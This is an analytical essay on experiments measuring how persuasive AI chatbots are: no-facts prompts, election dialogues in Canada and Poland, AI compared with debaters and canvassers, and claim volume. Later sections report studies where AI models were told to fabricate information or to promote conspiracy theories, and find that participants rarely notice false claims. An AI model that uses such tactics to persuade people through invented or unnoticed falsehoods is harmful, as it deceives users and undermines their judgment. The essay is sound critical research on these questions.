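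### What the no-facts instruction changed

In the No Facts prompt, Costello and colleagues instructed the AI that it "MUST NOT use rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" or other strategies based on reason. Despite its name, the prompt does not mention facts. The AI could still make clear that it thought the theory was false.

The AI mostly followed the No Facts prompt. It made 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. These claims are checkable statements about events, documents, findings or physical evidence, such as that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge. In the baseline condition, 80 per cent of the AI's first messages drew on credible sources and 63 per cent mentioned expert consensus, compared with 2 and 3 per cent under the No Facts prompt. Under that prompt, the AI still made about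 seven claims of some kind per conversation, but nearly half were definitions or background that had little bearing on whether the theory was true.

The AI filled the space with other material. Its score for stories, metaphors and examples rose by 1.83 standard deviations (SD), although the path model uses a slightly different version of this score, which rose by 1.30 SD. The AI appealed to empathy in 91 per cent of first messages, up from 54 per cent, for example by asking people to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11.

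The experiment therefore compares two quite different messages, and the 7.2 points combine the loss of the evidence with the effect of the stories and appeals that replaced it. Someone who has written a paragraph about why the twin towers fell might find a parable in reply patronising, in which case the bad substitute would account for part of the 7.2 points. If the stories instead persuaded some people, the evidence accounted for more than 7.2 points.

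Costello and colleagues say that the No Facts prompt removes several features at once, including specific facts, citations and precision, and that "facts" should be understood as a set of correlated properties. The prompt is therefore a bundled treatment, and its wording removes still more. It bans reasoning along with evidence, so the AI could not point out even a contradiction that required no facts. It also leaves out a phrase from the baseline prompt that told the AI to persuade the user "based on their reasoning". Some of the loss in persuasion may have occurred because the AI no longer answered what the person had said.

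### The same instruction in two elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested a similar ban on facts in politics. Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-wrote the paper, and the team based its no-facts prompt on the one used for conspiracy theories. The experiments therefore test whether the result extends to politics, but they are not an independent replication.

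The researchers recruited 1,530 people for an experiment on the 2025 Canadian federal election and 2,118 for one on the Polish presidential election. The AI argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. Participants rated their preference between the two on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation. The table gives the average shift in points towards the AI's candidate, with 95% intervals.

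| AI's candidate | Baseline prompt | No-facts prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.55 (2.71 to 6.39) | 2.01 (0.15 to 3.86) |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.15 (3.35 to 6.95) | 2.51 (0.98 to 4.05) |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.24 (2.70 to 7.79) | 1.90 (0.07 to 3.72) |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.17 (2.89 to 7.45) | 0.40 (−1.19 to 2.00) |

These are before-and-after changes, so they could include movement that had nothing to do with the AI. Adding the shifts for the two candidates in each country corrects for any general drift towards one candidate, because the drift raises one AI's shift and lowers the other's. Forbidding facts reduced this sum by roughly half in Canada, from 9.7 points to 4.5, and by more than three quarters in Poland, from 10.4 to 2.3.

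When the pro-Nawrocki AI used no facts, Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent. Lin and colleagues attribute this apparent backlash to the AI, but extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle anyway, and the experiment had no untreated group to show by how much.

The results for voting intentions are less consistent. The pro-Poilievre AI raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with facts and 2.5 without, a clear difference. For Carney, and for both candidates in the first round of the Polish election, the effect on vote choice did not differ reliably between the two prompts, although the estimated effect was smaller without facts for both Polish candidates.

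The first version of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* covered only US voters, and it identified successful strategies by checking which ones went with larger changes of opinion. In the published peer-review file, one referee objected that this evidence was correlational and asked for randomised prompts. Partly in response, the authors ran "knock-out" experiments, in which they forbid the AI to use one strategy and measure how much persuasion is lost.

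The new experiments changed the paper's conclusion, and another referee observed that its key message had moved from personalisation to facts. In the US data, responding to the person's particular concerns had strongly predicted persuasion. But when the researchers told the AI in Poland not to personalise its arguments, its persuasiveness did not fall significantly. The authors note that personalisation may matter more in a US presidential race, or that the original correlation may not have been causal. The result is a reason to be cautious about mechanisms inferred from transcripts.

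That referee also doubted that the no-facts prompt made sense, because it told the AI to focus on a candidate's qualifications and policies while avoiding specific facts about them. The referee thought this would confuse even a human. The referee also called the ban on critical thinking "extremely lobotomizing" and asked what an AI could say under such rules other than opinions or random words.

The authors replied that the prompt was meant to suppress persuasion by reason, and that the AI turned to storytelling and rapport instead. They added sample messages to the supplement. In one, the AI compares Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and then to a gardener tending the economy. They also showed that the AI had almost stopped using facts and evidence, and had made far fewer attempts to answer objections in advance.

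The referee accepted this, and the samples show that the AI produced coherent messages, but not that the messages were good. A skilled campaigner without any statistics would probably do better than the ship and the garden in the samples, perhaps by talking about a candidate's character or asking the voter questions. The experiments measure how much persuasiveness this AI loses, under this prompt, when it has to do without evidence. A better substitute for evidence might shrink that loss.

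Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, pointed out that the original prompt had told the AI to be "fact-based", so it was no surprise that it relied on facts. Another condition in Poland, in which the researchers gave the AI no advice on how to persuade, helps answer this objection. The AI did about as well as with the baseline prompt (a difference of −1.8 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 2.7) and used mostly the same strategies. These models seem to rely on facts even when they aren't told to.

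Taking away evidence and reasoning together removed about half of the AI's effect or more, both on conspiracy theories and in two elections. These no-facts results are consistent enough to support a fairly strong conclusion that the combination contributes to persuasion, but they can't show that the number of claims was responsible. A prompt that forbids arguments would make an AI less persuasive whether it had one excellent argument or twenty mediocre ones.

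### Fewer claims, no detectable loss

The short-reply condition comes closer to testing the number of claims, because the AI could use any kind of argument. It wrote 52 per cent fewer words than the baseline AI and made 32 per cent fewer claims, 17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 2.7 points more than in the baseline, though the difference is well within the range of chance. If the volume of facts drives persuasion, belief should have fallen by less than in the baseline.

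How large a loss should we have expected? From the averages of their randomised conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim goes with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, losing 8.5 claims would cost 8.5 × 0.30, or about 2.6 points. The interval for the short replies allows for a loss of at most 1.5 points, so the prediction lies outside it. The same calculation is possible for the other conditions that changed the number of claims:

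| Condition | Change in claims | Predicted change in effect at 0.30 per claim (points) | Observed change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Facts | −19.1 | −5.7 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Short replies | −8.5 | −2.6 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Just-the-Facts | +7.0 | +2.1 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Single message | −23.8 | −7.1 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |

The prediction is close to the No Facts result. It is also compatible with the Just-the-Facts result, but so is the possibility that claims have no effect at all. It fails for the two conditions in which the AI said less but could still argue normally. Limiting the AI to a single message removed more claims than No Facts did, yet it reduced persuasion less than half as much, even though participants also lost the chance to reply. This comparison is rough because the two results come from different experiments with different models, but it suggests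 that the kind of material the AI loses matters more than the number of claims.

In their reply to the referees, Lin and colleagues suggest that future work could use instrumental variables. The simplest version of this method divides a condition's effect on the outcome by its effect on the mediator. This gives 7.2 / 19.1, or 0.38 points per claim, for the No Facts condition and −2.7 / 8.5, or −0.32, for the short replies. The method requires the exclusion restriction, which here means that each instruction affects belief only through the number of claims. If that were true and every claim had the same effect, the two estimates should differ only by noise. Chance would not easily explain a difference this large, so at least one of those assumptions is probably wrong.

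### How much weight the short replies can bear

One could defend the volume hypothesis against this result by arguing that the figure of 0.30 may not apply to conspiracy beliefs. It comes from British attitudes to policy issues, many of which people had probably thought little about, whereas participants in the conspiracy experiments had chosen their own belief and usually held it firmly. Each claim might persuade them less, or more if it happened to undermine the reason they had given for their belief.

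The two teams also counted claims differently. If the extractor in the conspiracy experiments splits statements more finely, 8.5 of its claims correspond to fewer of the claims behind the 0.30 figure. The prediction would fall back inside the interval if this extractor found about 1.7 claims for every one the 2025 extractor found, which is quite possible given how much extraction methods vary.

Diminishing returns are another explanation, and the second experiment gives them some support. Compared with the control group, the single message lowered belief by 10.3 points with about 19 claims, or 0.55 points per claim. The full dialogue added 24 more claims but only 2.8 more points, or 0.12 per claim. If every halving of the number of claims reduces the effect by the same amount, these figures put that reduction at about 2.4 points. The short replies, with about a third fewer claims than the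 baseline, would then lose about 1.4 points, which is just inside their interval. A straight line at 0.30 points per claim fits badly, but a curve that flattens might fit well enough. If so, a company that wanted a more persuasive chatbot would gain little by adding claims to one that already makes 20 or 30 in a conversation.

The comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of about 6.8 points, and it excludes the predicted loss of 2.6 points only because the estimate was positive. If the true loss were 2.6 points, an estimate this favourable would occur about 1.5 per cent of the time, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. The preregistered regression, which allows for the greater variation in people's responses to the short replies, gives a wider interval, from a loss of about 2.0 points to a gain of 7.5. The prediction still falls outside it, but only by about half a point.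 A smaller value per claim, such as 0.1 points, would fit comfortably within either interval.

The instruction to be brief also changed more than the number of claims. The AI's score for rapport and common ground fell by 1.12 SD, while its score for facts and evidence fell by only 0.35 SD. If people found the friendly padding tiresome, removing it could have made up for the missing claims. Short messages are also easier to read to the end. The short-reply condition therefore bundles several changes, as the ban on evidence does, but it separates the amount of information from the kind of argument much better.

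Despite these limitations, the result deserves as much attention as the No Facts result, because both come from random assignment in the same experiment, with similar numbers of participants. Anyone who cites the No Facts condition as proof that facts matter should also mention that a third of the claims could be removed with no detectable loss of persuasion.

### Which claims the short replies kept

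The short replies may have worked because the AI dropped the claims that mattered least. In the baseline condition, a little under half of the claims were specific empirical ones. Another 23 per cent were definitions or banal background (such as that Parkland Hospital received both Kennedy and, later, Oswald), and 15 per cent were too general to verify. An AI could cut many of these without weakening its case.

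Shortening the replies did reduce the number of specific facts, from 12.5 to 7.9 per conversation. It did not reduce the number of logical inferences about what would follow if the theory were true, which was about 1.0 per conversation in the baseline (4.0 per cent of claims) and 1.2 in the short replies (6.7 per cent). Under the No Facts prompt, there was about one such inference in every eleven conversations. Across these three conditions, belief change follows the number of inferences more closely than the number of specific facts.

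This pattern fits the researchers' analysis of individual conversations, in which belief change correlated with the share of logical inferences but not with the number of specific facts. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of moral and political claims was associated with 2.0 points less belief change. The analysis did not adjust for condition, so this association may partly reflect the No Facts condition, where such claims were most common.

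The evidence that inferences persuade is suggestive at best. The researchers developed their six types of claim only after the extraction, replacing an earlier scheme that had five. When they used the number of inferences instead of the share, each additional inference was associated with 0.27 points more belief change, but the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.60. The average baseline conversation contained only about one inference, so a difference of 0.2 between conditions is tiny.

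After the first experiment, the researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them. Most of those who had received evidence named facts and logic tailored to what they had said. Those whose belief had not changed often complained of too little depth or evidence, which could support longer replies. But people may not know why they changed their minds, and crediting good evidence is more flattering than most other explanations. Their answers also don't show whether a few well-chosen facts or a large number of them persuaded them. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than its volume.

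## Experiments that slow the AI and shorten its messages

Even when told to be brief, the AI in the conspiracy experiment made about 18 claims per conversation, far more than a person typing replies could make. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made an AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, which reduced its claims to about 12. This time persuasion fell, by about 4 percentage points. They see this as evidence that AI is more persuasive than people because it delivers so much information.

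### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The slowed AI was one condition in a larger set of experiments comparing AI and human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the three on political attitudes, each participant discussed one of ten UK policy positions with an AI or a human, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. The AIs were leading models from several companies, all following the 2025 information prompt. The fourth experiment was about charitable donations.

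The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey-takers to world champions of competitive debating. The "selected laypeople" had finished near the top of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

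| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Effect compared with control, in pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |
| AI | | about 13 |

AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater. Slightly fewer people dropped out when their partner was an AI, but AI stayed ahead even in a worst-case calculation that allowed for the difference in dropout.

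These are total effects, so they don't explain why AI is more persuasive than debaters. An AI and a debater differ in what they know, how fluently they write, how fast they reply and how much they say, and any of these differences could contribute.

### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. For the second experiment, the researchers added a version of the AI that had to match the debaters' speed and length.

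The delay was easy to impose, since the software could hold back each message for a randomly drawn time averaging 92 seconds. Length was harder. When told to write about 51 words, some models regularly wrote more and others less. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $\bar E$ is the average length to match, $\bar M_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the sample already collected. If a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point and the goal was 51, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words. This adjustment matches the average length over the whole experiment, though not the length of each message.

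| | AI | Slowed AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Delay before each message (seconds) | under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 4.6 |
| Effect compared with AI, in pp (95% interval) | | −4.2 (−5.5 to −2.8) | −4.1 (−5.7 to −2.5) |

The debaters' figure of 4.6 claims per conversation is calculated from their improvement after coaching. They made about 1.6 more claims, a 54 per cent increase, which implies roughly 3.0 before coaching and 4.6 after.

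The slowed AI lost 4.2 pp and matched the coached debaters (difference 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations had as many turns as those of the unrestricted AI, so people leaving early can't explain the loss.

The restriction changed several things at once. It removed about two thirds of the claims, but also about four fifths of the words, which may have included explanations and examples that helped persuade people. It also added about ten minutes of waiting to a typical conversation, during which participants could think of objections or lose interest and open another browser tab. The 4.2 pp effect combines all these changes, and random assignment can't separate their individual effects.

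Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and argue back. If so, the same 37 claims would have persuaded people less if they had arrived slowly. The researchers point out that opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, and that they saw no sign of this when 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, so AI had kept 14 per cent of its effect and the humans 5 per cent. But the interval for the humans' remaining effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 pp, so they could have kept anything from none to about a quarter of their original effect. That range is too wide to show whose effect faded faster.

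"Human speed" also partly reflects the chat platform's restrictions. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner who could paste prepared answers would be much quicker.

The experiment supports the conclusion that AI's lead over debaters depends on producing a lot of text quickly. The researchers go further and argue that the text persuades people because it contains more claims. They base this on participants' ratings of their partners and on comparisons between conditions.

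### How participants rated the slowed AI

If the restriction works by removing information, participants should notice getting less. After each conversation, they rated their partner on several 0–100 scales. They rated the slowed AI about 11.8 points lower than the unrestricted AI on both the strength of its arguments and how much they felt they had learned. Ratings were also 6.8 points lower for feeling understood and 6.4 points lower for enjoyment, but 7.5 points higher for how human-like the AI seemed.

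This pattern is some evidence against the idea that the slowed AI did worse mainly because people found it cold or annoying. It is much weaker evidence that the number of factual claims matters, because an AI that kept all its facts but dropped the explanations would probably also get lower ratings for argument strength and learning. Enjoyment and feeling understood also fell by more than 6 points, which is large enough that it may explain some of the lost persuasion.

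Like the 2025 ratings of learning, these ratings may be a result of persuasion. The researchers make a similar point about their donation experiment, where participants rated the AI above the canvassers on every item, possibly because of "a general sense of having been convinced".

AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 percentage points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This is another hint that information matters, since people who know little have more to learn from a list of facts. But the people swayed by length alone in the 1985 experiment on environmental preservation also knew little, so the difference fits equally well with the idea that quantity works as a cue.

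### Thirteen conditions on one line

The most striking evidence is a graph of the first two experiments, which plots the persuasive effect of 13 conditions (four human, nine AI) against the average number of claims per conversation. The number of claims is on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. A straight line accounts for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect ($R^2 = 0.89$). The fit is about as good for the human conditions alone (0.89) and the AI conditions alone (0.90).

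The association is too close for claims and persuasion to be unrelated across these persuaders, but it doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion, because the researchers did not assign the number of claims. The debaters made more claims than most people would, but they had also prepared for hours and had spent an average of nine years learning to argue. A more capable AI model may likewise produce more facts, choose better ones and explain them more clearly. If general skill raises both the number of claims and persuasion, the two will be closely associated even if the facts contribute little.

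The fit among humans rests on only four points, and two of them are the same debaters before and after coaching. Four points with no underlying relationship would fit a line this well about 6 per cent of the time. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 pp, about the same as its lead over humans in general. So the strategy people reported seems to have made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on facts.

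The researchers also included the numbers of claims and words in the same model, and claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. This result deserves some weight because errors in counting claims should bias the comparison towards words. But claims can have the stronger association because they accompany something else that persuades, such as specific wording or a good argument. The model also leaves out the delay, which differed greatly between the AI and everyone else.

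### When AI's lead disappears from a regression

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could no longer detect AI's lead over humans once they adjusted for the logarithm of the number of claims. With the slowed AI excluded, humans were slightly less persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims, with an estimated difference of −0.9 pp (−3.0 to 1.1). The researchers fairly describe the pattern as consistent with claims accounting for much of AI's advantage.

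Controlling for the number of claims can reduce the coefficient on the AI indicator to zero even if claims have no effect on persuasion, so such a result doesn't prove that claims cause AI's lead. Suppose AI beats humans by 5 pp only because it writes more clearly. Suppose also that within each group, interested participants both ask for more facts and change their minds more, so that one extra log unit of claims (2.7 times as many) goes with 2 pp more persuasion. If the AI makes 2.5 log units more claims than the humans, the regression attributes 2.5 × 2 = 5 pp to claims, which is AI's whole lead, and the coefficient on the indicator is exactly zero.

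A coefficient can also be near zero because two direct effects cancel, such as AI's fluency making it more persuasive and its impersonal tone making it less so. The interval here is also wide enough to include −3.0 pp, at which factors other than claims would account for about half of AI's lead over the debaters.

Adding the slowed AI changes the coefficient from −0.9 to +1.4 pp (−0.1 to 3.0), so humans look slightly more persuasive than an AI that makes the same number of claims. The change is informative because the slowed AI falls in the gap between the debaters' few claims and the unrestricted AI's dozens. It persuaded people less than its number of claims would predict.

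### Two predictions from the slowed AI

For a rough estimate, assume that the slowed AI lost persuasion only because it made fewer claims, which favors the volume hypothesis. Going from 37 claims to 12 is a drop of ln(37/12) = 1.13 log units, so the 4.2 pp loss would make each log unit worth about 3.7 pp (4.2 / 1.13). If that value applies to everyone, it gives a prediction for each of the other comparisons.

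One of these is coaching. The 43 debaters who came back for the second experiment spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with the AI, read its prompt, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more claims. The increase in claims, 0.43 log units, should have added 1.6 pp. The observed gain was 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5).

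The result fits the prediction, but this is a weak test because no gain would also have fitted. The comparison was also not randomised. By then the debaters had more practice and another eight hours of research, which might have helped them regardless of any change in their claims.

In the other, more demanding comparison, the slowed AI made about 12 claims and the coached debaters about 4.6, a difference of 0.97 log units. The slowed AI should have won by about 3.6 pp, but they tied, and the interval excludes any lead above 1.6 pp.

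Noise in the value per log unit doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Both calculations use the result for the slowed AI, so an unlucky sample there would make the first too high and the second too low. Allowing for that, the shortfall is nearly three standard errors, based on the published intervals. Adding one to every count before taking logarithms, a common way to handle conversations with no claims, lowers the predicted lead only to 3.3 pp.

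The number of words predicts the tie much better. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, the slowed AI about 350 and the coached debaters about 280. If the loss of 4.2 pp came entirely from having fewer words, each log unit of words would be worth about 2.5 pp:

| Comparison | Predicted from claims (pp) | Predicted from words (pp) | Observed (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters after coaching, compared with before | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) |
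| Slowed AI, compared with coached debaters | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) |

(The first prediction based on words assumes that coaching didn't change the number of turns.) Delay would also predict a near tie, since the slowed AI and the debaters kept people waiting for similar lengths of time. These results don't show that words or delay is the true mechanism, and claims did better than words in the regression on conversations. But the experiment that comes closest to manipulating the amount of information does not favour claims over the other things it changed.

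### Possible explanations for the tie

The simplest explanation is that the restriction did some harm unrelated to the number of claims. The uncoached debaters made about 3.0 claims and trailed the AI by 6.0 pp, or about 2.4 pp per log unit. At that rate, cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 would account for 2.7 pp of the observed loss and leave 1.5 pp unexplained. The waiting could explain the rest, and so could the lack of space. The slowed AI made nearly two claims in each 55-word message, while the debaters made about one in a message of similar length, so the AI had less room to explain why a fact mattered or to answer what the person had just said. The 2.7 pp estimate already favors the volume hypothesis, because it attributes the AI's whole lead over the debaters to the number of claims.

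A debater's claim may also persuade more than an AI's. By the second experiment, the debaters had spent about 16 hours researching ten positions they chose and had practised on about 25 people, so they may have learned which facts work on whom. If so, the regression in which AI's lead disappeared is wrong, because it uses a single slope for humans and AI.

One slope may not fit even all AIs. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. They found that information-based prompts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so. The prompt may not have increased the number of claims GPT made, or the extra claims may have put people off. Either way, telling a model to use more information doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

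The extractor might have missed claims in human writing. Debaters working under time pressure may state facts loosely, without the dates and named studies that make a claim easy to recognise, and the 2025 extractor was checked by hand only on messages from GPT-4o. For the predicted lead to shrink to 1.6 pp, the debaters would need to have made about 7.8 claims, with the extractor finding only about six in ten. That would be a large error, but checking a few hundred human messages would show whether the extractor made it.

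The mismatch also depends on using the logarithm of the number of claims. If the relationship were linear, the slowed AI's loss of 4.2 pp for 25 fewer claims would be 0.17 pp per claim. Its lead over the coached debaters should then have been only about 1.2 pp, which is inside the interval. But at 0.17 pp each, the three claims that an uncoached debater made would account for only about half a point of an 8.3-point effect. The number of claims could then explain much of AI's lead over humans, but almost nothing about why humans persuade anyone or why debaters do better than laypeople. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues want it to explain persuasion by people as well as AI, which requires the logarithm.

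## Inaccurate claims and political action as tests of the explanation

Information density counts false claims as well as true ones. If the number of claims is what persuades people, an AI that makes up half its claims should persuade about as well as an accurate one that makes just as many. And if facts are the main way AI influences people in general, the information prompt should also be good at getting them to take political action. Researchers have tested both predictions, though less directly than some of the conclusions suggest.

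### The accuracy of persuasive models

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the accuracy of every extracted claim from 0 to 100, and they counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. The model's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' scores, and the fact-checkers' scores correlated at 0.67 with each other.

By this measure, the most persuasive conditions also produced unusually inaccurate claims. The researchers selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on their combination of AI model, prompt and training. According to the preprint, 29.7 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 per cent on average. The information prompt also lowered the share of accurate claims, from 78 to 62 per cent for the March 2025 version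 of GPT-4o and from 73 to 45 per cent for Grok-3.

Greater persuasiveness did not always go with lower accuracy. When the researchers trained open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasion did not detectably change. When they instead had a second model choose the most promising of at least a dozen candidate replies, persuasion rose by 2.3 pp and accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

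This trade-off describes what models produce when pushed to persuade, but it doesn't show that falsehoods cause the persuasion. A model asked for more facts than it can reliably recall may start inventing some, so that true and false claims increase together. Multiplying the published averages suggests that, under the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o went from about 7 accurate claims per conversation to 17, and from about 2 inaccurate claims to 10. Either increase could have caused the extra persuasion.

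Comparing models under the information prompt gives a hint that accuracy might matter:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share accurate | Accurate claims (approximate) | Effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 84% | 9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 16 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 62% | 17 | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 16 | 11.8 |

Grok-3 made the most claims but was 3.7 pp less persuasive than GPT-4.5. If every claim counted equally, Grok-3 should have been the more persuasive of the two, and if only accurate claims counted, they should have been equally persuasive. The result counts against the idea that only the total number of claims matters, but a comparison of four models that differ in many other ways can't settle the question.

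### An AI told to fabricate

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to manipulate accuracy directly by randomly assigning some participants to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B with the information prompt, and others to the same model with an added instruction to use fabricated information. The added instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points and changed persuasion by −0.73 percentage points (95% interval −1.74 to 0.28, p = .157). The researchers treat this as some evidence that inaccurate claims are a by-product of persuasive AI rather than a cause of its persuasiveness.

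The manipulation was too weak to support much of a conclusion. It lowered the share of accurate claims from roughly 75 per cent to about 73 per cent. In a conversation with 20 claims, that drop of 2.51 percentage points is about half a claim. If an accurate claim adds 0.30 pp of persuasion and an inaccurate one adds nothing, replacing half an accurate claim with an inaccurate one would reduce persuasion by 0.15 pp, far too little to detect when the interval is 2 pp wide.

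If the instruction affected persuasion only through accuracy, the result scales to a change in persuasion of −2.9 pp for a ten-point rise in the share of inaccurate claims, with an interval from about −6.9 to +1.1. This interval ignores the uncertainty in the 2.51, so the true range is wider. The data are therefore compatible with inaccurate claims reducing persuasion by a large amount or increasing it modestly.

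It's unclear why the instruction had so little effect. The model may have mostly failed to follow it, or the standard information prompt may already have led it to make up so many claims that asking for more made little difference.

### Holding the total number of claims constant

In a second analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues regressed the average attitude change in each condition on its average number of claims, $N$, and its average number of inaccurate claims, $F$. They report that inaccurate claims never had a significant positive coefficient. To see what that coefficient measures, write $A$ for the number of accurate claims, so that $N = A + F$:

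$$Y = \alpha + \beta N + \gamma F = \alpha + \beta A + (\beta+\gamma)F$$

An accurate claim is worth $\beta$ and an inaccurate one $\beta+\gamma$. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the difference between them, because with the total fixed, one more inaccurate claim means one fewer accurate claim. The published coefficients imply these values:

| Data | Accurate claim (pp) | Inaccurate claim (pp) | Difference (95% interval) |
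|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, first conversation | 1.21 | −2.24 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) |
| Round 1, second conversation | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) |
| Round 2 | 0.49 | 0.14 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) |
| Round 3 | 0.31 | 0.01 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) |

The regressions do not support the idea that accuracy is irrelevant. In two of the four datasets, inaccurate claims were associated with reliably less persuasion than accurate ones, and in the third round they seem to have added no persuasion.

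These values are not credible as causal effects, though. It's hard to believe that each inaccurate claim in the first row reduced persuasion by 2.2 pp. Those conversations involved 13 models of very different ability, and only 40 per cent of the smallest model's claims were accurate. A model that weak presumably also writes badly and misunderstands objections, so its false claims may just be a sign that it is a poor persuader.

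Adjusting for the total number of claims is also a post-treatment adjustment, since the assigned model and prompt determine that total. Besides introducing the usual bias, it removes what might be the main way fabrication helps, which is by increasing the number of claims. For example, a model might have only 15 true facts to offer on a topic and invent 10 more. If each claim adds 0.3 pp of persuasion for readers who can't tell true from false, fabrication makes the model 3 pp more persuasive. But the regression compares it with another model that made 25 true claims and was equally persuasive, so the coefficient on inaccurate claims is zero. A null result therefore doesn't show that fabrication fails to make an AI more persuasive.

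### Do people notice false claims?

In the experiments with expert human persuaders, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well ($R^2 = 0.75$) than the total number of claims did (0.89). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that persuasion depends on how many claims a persuader makes, whether or not they are accurate. They also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with the third round of the earlier experiments.

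With only 13 conditions, the gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is weak evidence. The accuracy of the claims was not experimentally assigned, and it varied widely across models, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. If the most persuasive models happened to include some inaccurate ones, the total number of claims would predict persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, even if false claims had no effect.

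There is better evidence that people rarely notice falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". The measures may partly explain this weak correlation. A claim that gets a statistic wrong can score below 50 without looking like a lie, and in a short conversation with a human, one wrong claim out of two makes the share 50 per cent. Still, a correlation this close to zero suggests that most participants couldn't tell an accurate persuader from an inaccurate one.

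If people can't tell that a claim is false, it may well persuade them as much as an equally plausible true one. But true claims may not be as plausible, or as useful to the argument, as the ones an AI would invent.

### An AI told to be accurate

Experiments in which an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory varied accuracy much more strongly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited Americans who were unsure about a theory and measured their belief before and after a conversation with the AI. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against.

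In the next experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Among the claims it made for the theories, the share that was clearly false (scoring below 40) fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. The number of relevant factual claims per conversation, averaged over arguing for and against the theories, hardly changed, from 12.6 to 12.0. Yet the AI now raised belief by only 4.6 points. Its ability to argue against the theories did not detectably change.

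Persuasion fell by more than half while the number of claims stayed almost the same, which seems to be a serious problem for the volume hypothesis. The drop is partly explained by the AI not following its instructions. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of the standard effect.

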